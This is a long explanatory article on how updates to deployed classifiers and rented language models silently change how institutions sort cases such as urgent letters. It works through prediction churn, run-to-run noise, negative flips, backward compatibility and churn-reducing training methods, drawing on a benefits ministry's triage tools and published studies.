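# Silent reclassification: how updates to deployed AI models change the way institutions sort cases

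## How institutions use models to sort cases, and what silent reclassification is

Insurers use AI models to sort claims, hospitals to sort patients, social media companies to sort posts and employers to sort applicants. The category often determines what happens next, such as how soon a person looks at the case. Silent reclassification occurs when someone replaces or alters the model, or the system that runs it, and some cases then go into a different category without the institution knowing. The cases, the written instructions and the policy stay the same.

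A fictional office receives 10,000 letters a month and uses a model to sort them into urgent and routine. About 1,000 are urgent. Urgent letters reach a person within a day, while routine ones wait in a queue.

### From the letter to the person who answers it

Britain's benefits ministry runs two tools much like this. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record, describes how one of them works. People who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, send their case managers about 2 million messages a month through an online journal. The tool searches each message for certain words and phrases, each of which has a weight, and combines the weights of those it finds into a score that estimates the probability that the message is urgent. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the ministry, the message is flagged in red on the case manager's dashboard. The case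 manager can open that message ahead of the others, and a person then decides what to do about it.

A program that assigns cases to categories is a classifier. This one is a logistic regression, about the simplest kind in use:

$$P(\text{urgent}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta^{\top}x}}$$

Here $x$ records which phrases occur in the message and $\beta$ holds their weights. The model computes the score, but the institution chooses the threshold. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as spam, and with 0.95, only the first does.

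In 2024, about 15% of the messages flagged by the ministry's tool were urgent (its precision), and the tool caught about 80% of the urgent messages (its recall). The ministry expected low precision because urgent messages are so rare. Staff still review unflagged messages in the ordinary course of work, so a message the tool misses is delayed but still read. At both the ministry and the letter office, the category determines how soon staff read a message.

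### Two ways to fix a category

The older way to set what "urgent" means in a model is to train it on labelled examples. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, describes how this is usually done. An institution turns its policy into guidelines, people label cases by those guidelines, and a classifier is trained on the labels. The ministry's message tool was trained on 53,635 messages that specialist staff had flagged as urgent and a sample of about 5.4 million others. Staff had flagged only messages that contained particular key words, so some urgent messages without those words went into the data as non-urgent. This mislabelling became part of what "urgent" means in the tool. The model's weights and the threshold fix that meaning until someone retrains the model or moves the threshold.

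In the newer method, an institution writes a description of the category and gives it to a large language model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation in which the policy guidelines become part of the prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt consists of a task instruction, the policy and the content, in that order. The model gives a probability for each label, and the institution can apply a threshold to it as before.

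Underneath, the arithmetic is a relative of the ministry's formula. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, present a language model as a vastly extended logistic regression. It computes thousands of features of the input, a list of numbers $h$, and turns them into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next:

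$$P(\text{next token}=t_i\mid\text{input})=\frac{e^{w_i^{\top}h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^{\top}h}}$$

Each $w_i$ is the set of learned weights for one token. If the prompt asks the model to answer "urgent" or "routine", the probabilities of those two words serve as a score. But the office did not choose these weights, and they may not reflect any of its letters.

Written instructions are attractive because they are quick to change. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that an institution can change its rules by editing a sentence, with no retraining. But the sentence still has to be interpreted. Suppose the office's instruction is to mark a letter urgent if the writer may come to serious harm without a reply within days. A tenant writes that her payment has not arrived and her rent is due on Friday. The instruction leaves open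 whether this counts as serious harm. In an office of people, habit and a supervisor would settle the question. Here the model settles it, and its "reading" of the instruction is the pattern of answers it gives across all the letters that the wording leaves open.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes the ministry's other tool, which handles about 25,000 scanned documents a day. The wording of the labels can matter a lot, because a small language model called BART turns each label into a short statement and scores how well the letter supports it. Letters that suggest a vulnerable writer go into a queue and onto a daily list, which an analytics team checks before passing it on. During development, the team adjusted the synonyms for each label and the confidence thresholds.

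### How much of the category is the model's

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 3,249 texts and asked which ones recorded a protest, under the definition used by ACLED, a project that catalogues political violence and demonstrations. The share of texts labelled as protests was 22% for Qwen 3.6 27B, 30% for Gemma 4 31B and 54% for Claude Sonnet 5. Yet each model correctly answered 48 or 49 of 50 questions on a quiz about the protest and assassination definitions, which had no texts to label.

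That gap should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers deliberately picked many borderline texts. The models could also answer "indeterminate", so part of the gap may come from how often each one did so. The models came from three different makers and probably differ more than two versions of one model would. The written definition also mattered more than the choice of model. Across five competing definitions of protest, the share of texts each model counted as protests ranged from under 10% to over 65%. Even so, one model counted more than twice as many protests as another when both were given exactly the same wording.

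A category's name influences how a model sorts cases, separately from its definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations*, shuffled the definitions in a codebook so that the description of one kind of protest appeared under the name of another. On protest reports, the small model Mistral-7B followed the name's usual meaning 56% of the time and the supplied definition 11% of the time. This was a harsh test on small models, and a model that ignores a mismatched definition may well follow a sensible one, as the models in Mamaev and colleagues' study mostly seem to have done. Still, if an office names a category "urgent", what the model already associates with that word will probably affect which cases it puts there.

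Models disagree mainly on hard cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders apply identical codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. On a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (an even split), the models' disagreement in the more reliable studies averaged 0.075 where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where they were divided. Rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement among the humans from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models improved too. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but each set the boundary between categories in a different place on regulatory text.

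A careful instruction makes the definition of "urgent" depend less on the model, though it is hard to see how it could remove that dependence entirely. Any competent model will probably classify a letter that mentions suicide as urgent, but models may disagree about the tenant's letter. If the model's reading is part of the definition, then replacing the model changes the definition even when the written instruction stays the same.

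### Three conditions

Silent reclassification has three conditions. The case and the instructions are the same. The model or its serving system has changed, and the case would get a different category as a result. The institution that relies on the category does not know. If $f_v(x,p)$ is the category that version $v$ gives to case $x$ under instruction $p$, the first two conditions come to

$$f_{\text{old}}(x,p)\neq f_{\text{new}}(x,p)$$

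The definition uses "would" because the office runs each letter through the model only once and doesn't change old labels. The tenant's letter arrives in June and goes to the routine pile, but in May it would have gone to the urgent pile. The definition doesn't specify which version of the model was right, so the change may be an improvement.

The second condition covers more than the model's weights. Most institutions that use large language models rent them from a provider, which runs the model. The institution, as the deployer, sends its cases to an endpoint, the address where the provider accepts requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) notes that providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the endpoint stays the same. The model name in the request may also stay the same, if it is an alias that the provider can point to a newer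 version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists other parts that can change while the weights stay fixed, including the provider's standing instructions to the model, its safety filters and the routing of requests. According to Neumann and colleagues, those standing instructions normally take priority over the customer's, so how the model applies the office's definition of "urgent" also depends on instructions the office does not control.

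The hardware may also have a small effect on a model's labels. When Mamaev and colleagues reran two models on a second platform, about 1% of the labels changed. They did not repeat the run on the first platform, so some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

An institution that runs its own model is safer from outside changes. The ministry's letter scanner is not connected to the internet, so BART's maker cannot replace the model remotely. The ministry's own developers could replace it, though, and doing so without telling the people who rely on the lists would still meet the conditions for silent reclassification.

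### What happens when one condition is missing

The letters can change while the model stays the same. For example, a cold winter might bring more mail about unpaid heating bills, so that the urgent pile grows from 1,000 letters to 1,400. The model still gives each letter the category it would have given it in summer. This is data drift, a change in the mix of inputs. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customer demographics slowly change.

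Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. For example, if the government cuts the deadline for returning a form from three months to one week, letters asking about that form become urgent, but the model still files them as routine. In silent reclassification, an update to the model changes the label it gives a letter, even though the right category has stayed the same.

These two definitions come from Zhou (2026), *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, but usage varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint probability of inputs and right answers, $P(X,y)=P(X)\,P(y\mid X)$, so the term also covers data drift. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) treats silent provider updates and shifts in the input as separate sub-classes of "model drift". Because the vocabulary is loose, a team that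 hears "drift" may look for the cause in its mail when the provider has updated the model.

An unchanged model can also sort the same case differently from one run to the next, because language models often produce their answers partly at random. A letter may be labelled urgent on one run and routine on the next. When Mamaev and colleagues reran 182 labelling tasks on Claude Sonnet 5 with the same prompts, 8.2% of the labels changed. In one unusual case, all 50 claims in a batch went from "indeterminate" to "exclude". The noise floor is the share of cases that an unchanged version labels differently when rerun, and the office can conclude little from a difference between versions unless it exceeds that floor.

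An institution can also change how a model sorts cases by openly changing its instructions. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which counts protests in the United States, tightened its rules between 2021 and 2024 and stopped counting labour strikes and strikers' pickets. When Mamaev and colleagues replaced the old rules with the new ones in Gemma's instructions, Gemma moved 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way. Someone who saw only the labels could easily mistake this for a change in the model. But people chose and published the new rules, and critics can ask them to defend their decision.

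The last condition is that the office doesn't know its letters are being sorted differently. If the provider warns the office, and the office runs old letters through both versions, checks which ones move and accepts the result, the same letters change piles but the reclassification is no longer silent. Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" differently, as a change that materially affects behaviour without public disclosure. Their definition includes an update that the provider discloses privately to its customers, even if the office knows about it, but excludes one announced on a web page that nobody in the office reads. The office may also know that a new version exists without knowing what it does. An engineer may have read the notice while the manager who answers for the urgent pile doesn't know that letters have left it.

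### Why no alarm goes off

Ordinary monitoring software checks for failed requests, late replies and output in the wrong format. A changed classification triggers none of these checks, because the model still returns one of the two words the office asked for. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, observe that such systems tend to fail without a crash or an error code, and that a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. The office's own change log does not help either, because, as Zhou notes, a provider's update can alter behaviour with no visible change to the code of the application that uses the model. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a case from 2023 in which no production alert fired, and developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 learned of changed behaviour from developer forums about a week after it began.

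The staff are not much better placed to notice the change. They see the letters in the urgent pile, but a letter that would have gone there before the update looks like any other routine letter until someone opens it.

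## Prediction churn: cases that change category while accuracy barely moves

Suppose the letter office tests a new version before switching to it. Staff label a sample of letters by hand and find that the old version sorts 90% of them correctly and the new one 91%. Even with this small change in accuracy, anywhere from 1% to 19% of the letters in the sample could change piles.

Prediction churn is the share of cases on which two versions give different labels, whichever is right:

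$$C(f_{\text{old}},f_{\text{new}})=P\big[f_{\text{old}}(X)\neq f_{\text{new}}(X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is a letter drawn at random from the office's mail. The definition comes from *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016), a paper written mostly at Google about replacing one classifier with the next. The office can compute churn without labelling any letters, because the formula only compares the two versions' predictions and doesn't use the correct answers.

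### What two accuracies allow

With two categories, the versions disagree about a letter only when one is right and the other wrong. Cormier and colleagues call the disagreement a win if the new version is right and a loss if the old one was. (Other researchers call a loss a negative flip.) If $W$ and $L$ are the shares of all letters that are wins and losses, churn is $W+L$ and the gain in accuracy is $W-L$. With $a$ for accuracy, it follows that

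$$C=(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}})+2L$$

The two accuracies fix the first term but not the second. There may be no losses at all. At the other extreme, every error the new version makes is a loss, so that $L=1-a_{\text{new}}$. When an update raises accuracy, churn therefore lies somewhere in this range:

$$a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}}\;\le\; C\;\le\;(1-a_{\text{old}})+(1-a_{\text{new}})$$

For 90% and 91%, the example in *Launch and Iterate*, the range runs from 1% to 19%. In a month of 10,000 letters, the two extremes look like this:

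| | Lowest churn | Highest churn |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Old right, new wrong (losses) | 0 | 900 |
| Old wrong, new right (wins) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Both versions wrong | 900 | 0 |
| Letters that change piles | 100 | 1,900 |

With more than two categories, both versions can be wrong about a case and still disagree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that the rate of disagreement still cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, because at least one version must be wrong wherever they differ. Two versions that are each 99% accurate can therefore disagree on at most 2% of cases. High churn is possible only on tasks where the models still make a fair number of errors.

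### Why high churn makes an improvement hard to prove

To tell whether the extra point of accuracy is real or a fluke of the sample, the office needs people to label only the letters on which the versions differ, since the rest cannot favour either one. If the versions are equally good, each difference is as likely to be a win for the new version as a loss. Cormier and colleagues calculate that, at the usual 5% significance level, the new version needs at least 9 wins in 10 differences, 59 in 100 or 527 in 1,000.

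In the lowest-churn case every difference is a win, so 10 labels are enough. In the highest-churn case there are 10 wins for every 9 losses, and the paper estimates that the office needs almost 1,000 labels. That estimate is optimistic, because among 1,000 such differences the office should expect about 526 wins, one short of the threshold, which gives it only about an even chance of proving a real improvement. For a 95% chance, it would need about 3,900 labels by the same arithmetic, or two months' worth of differences at this office.

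High churn also makes it expensive to prove that accuracy has stayed the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates that an evaluator needs 1,855 labelled cases to show that two models are within two points of each other when churn is 12% and the true difference is zero. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, note that companies often have no true labels for the cases in dispute and must pay people to judge them. An office that cannot afford this will probably rely on the headline accuracy.

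### Churn without new data

Two versions of a model can disagree even if their makers changed nothing on purpose, because a neural network starts from random weights and processes its training examples in random order. Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeatedly trained the same image classifiers on the same data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, every run reached about 76% accuracy, but any two runs disagreed on about 15% of the images.

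On a smaller image set, churn was about 8%. Using the same starting weights and order of examples in every run eliminated it on ordinary processors. On graphics chips, the usual hardware for training, 3.7% remained because the chips' arithmetic varies slightly from run to run.

These percentages come from image models from 2021 and will not apply to a language model that sorts letters. A provider's update usually changes much more than the random start, which should raise churn, though churn should be lower if the provider builds the new version on the old one's weights.

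Chance has this much influence because many different models fit the same data about equally well. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, start from a baseline model $h_0$ and collect every model whose error $M$ is at most a small amount $\epsilon$ higher:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon(h_0)=\{h: M(h)\le M(h_0)+\epsilon\}$$

A problem has predictive multiplicity when good models give conflicting labels to the same case. Researchers who trained ordinary neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data found that the good models conflicted on 2% to 5% of cases.

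They then imitated updates by adding training data. Adding the last 5% of the data changed 0.7% to 2.9% of the labels, and doubling the data changed 4% to 6%. The good models already disagreed on 73% to 85% of the cases that flipped after the small update, and on 47% to 68% of those that flipped after the large one. An institution that trains its own classifier could therefore find many of the vulnerable cases in advance by training several good models and seeing where they disagree. A deployer that rents a language model cannot retrain it this way.

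### The noise floor

Some of the churn an office measures comes from run-to-run noise rather than the update. Suppose a version labels letter $x$ urgent with probability $q(x)$. Two runs of that version disagree about the letter with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is 50% when $q$ is 0.5 and 18% when it is 0.9. This probability, averaged over all letters, is the noise floor, $N$.

Now suppose the office runs each version once. The labels differ with probability $q_{\text{old}}(1-q_{\text{new}})+q_{\text{new}}(1-q_{\text{old}})$. Rearranging this and averaging over the letters gives

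$$C=\frac{N_{\text{old}}+N_{\text{new}}}{2}+E\big[(q_{\text{old}}(X)-q_{\text{new}}(X))^2\big]$$

Only the last term reflects a difference between the versions. If measured churn is 10% and both noise floors are 8%, that difference accounts for two percentage points. The share of letters affected could be much larger than 2%. A letter whose chance of being labelled urgent falls from 90% to 60% counts as 0.09 in the average, so the two points could come from shifts of that size in 22% of the letters.

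Noise floors vary widely. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a small classifier made the same 2,294 decisions when rerun with the cases grouped and ordered differently. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) scored a set of language models twice on the same questions, and 5.4% of 4,116 results flipped. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a deployment in which, across five runs, the label varied on 11 of 70 prompts and the passage the model cited as evidence varied on 23, so an auditor who checks the reasons as well as the label would find that model about twice as unstable.

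Running the same model again can change some labels, and how many depends on the model, so a figure for the old version may not fit the new one. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models each label 3,000 tweets three times for offensive language and hate speech. Six models averaged above 0.79 for agreement across their own runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. The seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the task setup.

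Many users set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks its most probable next token, but this does not remove all the noise on rented models. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how servers process requests in batches. Different texts can still contain the same label, so the labels probably vary less than the texts do.

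### How much churn real updates cause

A provider can make a model cheaper to run by compressing it, which means storing its weights with less precision. Singh gathered 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on a single task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong was 12%. Accuracy was the same in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

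Most of these were models from 2023 that volunteers had compressed. Among more recent compressed models from a single vendor, median churn was 4.8% and the median change in accuracy was 0.9 points. Compression now changes models less, but churn is still about five times the change in accuracy.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, studied full version updates and separated change from noise by asking every question ten times. The method adapts the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. For each question $i$, it divides the change in the share of correct answers, $p$, by the standard error of that difference:

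$$\text{RCI}_i=\frac{p_{i,\text{new}}-p_{i,\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

A change is reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Cacioli gave two pairs of models 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but performance changed reliably on 21% of the questions, improving on 11.0% and getting worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and performance changed reliably on 28% of the questions, improving on 15.3% and getting worse on 12.7%.

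The threshold is lenient. A move of two answers in ten counts as reliable, but a model that gets a question right half the time will show a gap at least that large between two batches of ten about half the time, even without an update. Counting only moves of at least four answers in ten gives about 15% for the Llama pair and 24% for the Qwen pair. But the figures are too low in another respect, because they exclude switches from one wrong answer to another.

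For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared one run of each version at temperature zero. Of the 425 questions that had changed reliably, 179 (42%) showed no change in this comparison. If a model used to answer a question correctly nine times in ten and now does so six times in ten, the correct answer is still its most likely one, so a single run at temperature zero gives the same answer as before. A quarter of the 329 questions that did flip were false alarms that had not changed reliably.

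All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the old versions answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Larger models make fewer errors, which leaves less room for churn. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a similar experiment on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a change only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. Depending on the test and the pair of models, 12% to 24% of questions changed. Where average accuracy rose, the newer model still did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of questions. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random, about half of the reliable changes did not show up, so single runs did no better than in Cacioli's study.

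So churn persists in much stronger models, at least on hard questions. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to change. They did not use MMLU-Pro, the source of Cacioli's questions, because only 2 of 30 sampled questions produced mixed results in any of the three models. An office that handles mostly easy letters should expect much less churn than these figures suggest.

### Which cases are most exposed

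The cases most likely to change category are those the model was already unsure about, because a small shift in a letter's score changes its category only if the score was near the threshold. When the *Sirius-Tiamat* classifier was compressed, storing the weights in 8 bits changed 34 of its 2,294 decisions and storing them in 4 bits changed 253, mainly where the model was unsure. *Sirius-Tiamat* notes that users would also find changes hardest to notice in these cases.

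But the old model's confidence only partly predicts which correct answers an update will turn wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates of small open models. They compared pairs of questions, one that the update turned from right to wrong and one that stayed right. On a broad multiple-choice test, the task most like sorting letters, the old model had been less confident about the question that turned wrong in 74% to 84% of pairs. On programming tasks the figure was between 44% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

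Some cases also switch from one consistent answer to another. Among the Qwen questions that changed reliably, the median shift was nine answers in ten. Rerunning the old version would not have identified those questions as unstable. Experience with a different model would not have helped much either, because the questions that changed in the Llama update were almost unrelated to those that changed in the Qwen update. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 got worse at law.

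### If accuracy rises, does churn matter?

Suppose the update from 90% to 91% comes with 11% churn. Each month 600 letters move to the right pile and 500 to the wrong one, so the office makes 100 fewer errors. This is an improvement for a manager who is responsible only for the total number of misfiled letters. It would also be an improvement for a company choosing which advertisements to show, where each error does little harm and about as much as any other. Even the letter writers have some reason to welcome the update beforehand, since each of them has a slightly better chance of being sorted correctly and nobody has a claim to keep benefiting from the old version's mistakes.

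The argument weakens when some errors are much worse than others. A suicidal person's letter in the routine pile lowers accuracy by the same amount as a thank-you note in the urgent pile. If the 500 losses include more letters from suicidal people than the 600 wins do, the more accurate version does more harm.

An update that improves average accuracy can still leave some people worse off. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe a lender whose new model is more accurate on average but rejects applicants the old one would have approved. Some of those rejections will be correct, but a creditworthy applicant who is wrongly rejected doesn't benefit from better decisions about other people. They add that in medicine, an update that improves average performance can change the treatment a particular patient receives.

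For borderline cases, a rise in accuracy may be irrelevant. Suppose a tenant whose rent is due on Friday writes a letter that two careful staff members might sort differently. If an update moves the letter to the routine pile, the change counts as an improvement or an error depending on which of them labelled the test sample. If she asks why her letter waited, the office cannot answer that the new version is more accurate, because that gain came from other people's letters.

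## Backward compatibility: which changes break what users relied on

People who work with a sorting model learn which cases it handles well and which it gets wrong. After a year with the old version, the letter office's staff may know that it handles medical letters well and often misfiles letters about evictions, so they check the eviction letters and leave the medical ones alone. An update can make both habits useless. Backward compatibility is the degree to which a new version preserves the behaviour that users and downstream systems relied on. Researchers mostly measure it by counting how many of the new version's errors the old version didn't make.

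### Three measures on one table

Take again the update from 90% to 91% accuracy with 11% churn, which corrects 600 old errors a month and introduces 500 new ones:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |

The 500 new errors are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all cases that are negative flips. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) adds two measures. Backward trust compatibility (BTC) is the share of cases the old version labeled correctly that the new version also labels correctly. Backward error compatibility (BEC) is the share of the new version's errors that the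 old version also made.

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{500}{10{,}000}=5\%\qquad \text{BTC}=\frac{8{,}500}{9{,}000}\approx 94.4\%\qquad \text{BEC}=\frac{400}{900}\approx 44.4\%$$

The new version still correctly sorts about 94% of the letters the old one sorted correctly, but more than half of its errors are new to staff. Srivastava and colleagues want developers to report both BTC and BEC, because BTC can be high even when most of the errors are new. If the new version misfiled only ten letters a month, all of which the old one had sorted correctly, BTC would be 99.9% and BEC would be zero.

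New errors can also break software that depends on the model. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that scans receipts with a character-recognition model and checks them against a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc." with two zeros. An update makes the model more accurate overall, but it now reads some zeros as the letter O. The fake name comes out as "Google llc.", which is not on the list, and the receipt goes through.

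Chance alone can lower BTC to around 94%. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a logistic regression twice on identical credit data, both models were about 70.5% accurate, but the second had a BTC of 94.5% and a BEC of 78.3%, so more than a fifth of its errors were new.

Published negative flip rates use two denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all cases, while Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right. The office's rate is 5% by the first definition and 5.6% by the second, which equals 100% minus BTC. The gap is much wider when the old version got few cases right. In one update tested in *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), the old model solved only 3.4% of a set of school maths problems. Negative flips were 2% of all the problems, but 59% of those the old model had solved.

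To allow for differences in accuracy, Yan and colleagues also compute a relative rate by dividing the NFR by the rate expected if the two versions erred independently. For the office, the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.09, or 8.1%, so the relative rate is about 62%.

### A better model can make a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) make the main argument for treating new errors as worse than old ones in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short version of their conference paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict which discharged patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may now make wrong decisions about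 patients for whom the old advice was good.

In their notation, $m(x)$ means that the user trusts the model on case $x$, and $A(x,h(x))$ means that model $h$ recommends the right action. An update from $h_1$ to $h_2$ is compatible with this user if

$$\forall x:\;[m(x)\wedge A(x,h_1(x))]\Rightarrow A(x,h_2(x))$$

The new version must be right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it was right. A developer with many users can't track what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter condition that drops $m(x)$, the term for the user's trust, and requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. Srivastava and colleagues later used the name BTC for the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

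An experiment tested the argument with paid online workers playing a game about inspecting boxes. For each box, an AI named Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a "compute" button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. To make money, a worker had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

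After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the rule behind its errors stayed the same. Others got a compatible update, which limited the errors to a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on boxes where Marvin had been reliable. Workers did better with the compatible update than they would have with no update, and worse with the incompatible one.

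A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin errs accepts 80 boxes in 100 and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall among those 80 boxes. She then gains $2.60 on 65 boxes and loses $2.40 on the other 15, which leaves her with 20 cents. If she had known from the start where the new version errs, she would have earned $3.40.

Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty for errors to imitate high-stakes work, and the update would have done less damage with a smaller one. The workers also saw the result after every box, and their performance recovered as they learned the new pattern. Feedback in an office is much slower, because a misfiled letter may sit in the routine pile for weeks before anyone opens it, so the damage would probably last longer there. But staff who never worked out where the old version was reliable would lose less from an update.

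Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training classifiers on 200 examples, and then again on 5,000, to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The new classifiers ranked cases better every time, but compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%. The lowest figure needs some caution, because some of the lost successes may come from a shift in the cut-off between the two categories, which affects compatibility but not the ranking score. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a very large update.

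### Training a version that keeps the old one's successes

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the new version until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The old version plays no part, so nothing steers the new one away from new errors. Bansal and colleagues' remedy is an extra penalty on errors in cases the old version got right:

$$L_c=L+\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[h_1(x)=y]\cdot L$$

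Here $L$ is the usual loss (the penalty for a poor prediction), $y$ is the right label and $\lambda$ sets the extra weight. On their small classifiers, this method improved compatibility a fair amount before accuracy fell. It worked less well on the large image networks of Yan and colleagues, where negative flips fell from 6.4% to 5.7% on one collection of photographs and rose from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a weight large enough to matter without making the network memorise its examples.

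#### Blending the old version's answers into the labels

Developers can also change the labels used to train the new version. Cormier and colleagues proposed this in the paper that defined churn, and *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) calls it the anchor loss. Suppose staff labelled a training letter urgent, and the old version had given it a 70% chance of being urgent. The old version was right, so the developer blends its prediction with the label. With equal weights, the new target is 85%. If the old version had given it a 40% chance, it would have been wrong, and the developer would use the staff's label alone, perhaps with less weight.

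Distillation blends the two for every letter, including those the old version got wrong, so the letter at 40% gets a target of 70% urgent. Developers originally used distillation to train a small model to imitate a large one. Jiang and colleagues proved that it is also the solution to a problem about churn. Let $p(x)$ be the true probabilities of each category for a letter, $g(x)$ the old version's and $h(x)$ the new version's. The developer wants the lowest expected loss $R$, with churn $C$ below some limit:

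$$\min_h R(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(h)\le\epsilon$$

One way to solve this is to put a price $\mu$ on churn and minimise $R+\mu C$. With the standard loss and the standard measure of distance between probabilities, that sum equals a constant plus

$$E\Big[-\sum_y\big(p_y(x)+\mu\,g_y(x)\big)\log h_y(x)\Big]$$

This is smallest when the new version's probabilities are a weighted average of the true ones and the old version's:

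$$h^*(x)=\lambda\,p(x)+(1-\lambda)\,g(x),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+\mu}$$

Training on labels blended with weight $\lambda$ gives the same answer, so a developer can tighten or loosen the limit on churn by changing $\lambda$. But $C$ measures how far the probabilities move, not how many labels change, so a letter scored at 51% can still switch piles after a tiny move.

Jiang and colleagues found that distillation did considerably better than the anchor loss. They attribute this to the anchor loss discarding the old version's information about doubtful cases. For example, an old version might give each letter in a group a 60% chance of being urgent, correctly, because 60% of them are. Under the anchor loss with equal blending, the letters labelled urgent get a target of 80% and those labelled routine get a target of zero. The average target is 48%, so the new version files them all as routine,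 even though the old version's estimate was right. Halving the weight of the routine labels would fix this example, so the harm depends on the settings.

#### Pulling harder where the old version was right

Plain distillation also pulls the new version towards the old one's errors. The method of Yan and colleagues, focal distillation, keeps a basic pull on every case and strengthens it where the old version was right. For each case, the added penalty is

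$$\big(\alpha+\beta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{old version right}]\big)\cdot D(\text{new},\text{old})$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two versions' outputs. They trained the same network twice on the ImageNet photographs, which gave 6.44% negative flips without treatment. Plain distillation ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) cut this to 3.90%. Applying the pull only where the old version was right ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$) was less effective, at 5.25%, because a network can't easily learn another's behaviour from a selected part of it. The best setting, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, gave 2.35%. At $\beta=20$ the rate was 6.94%, worse than no treatment.

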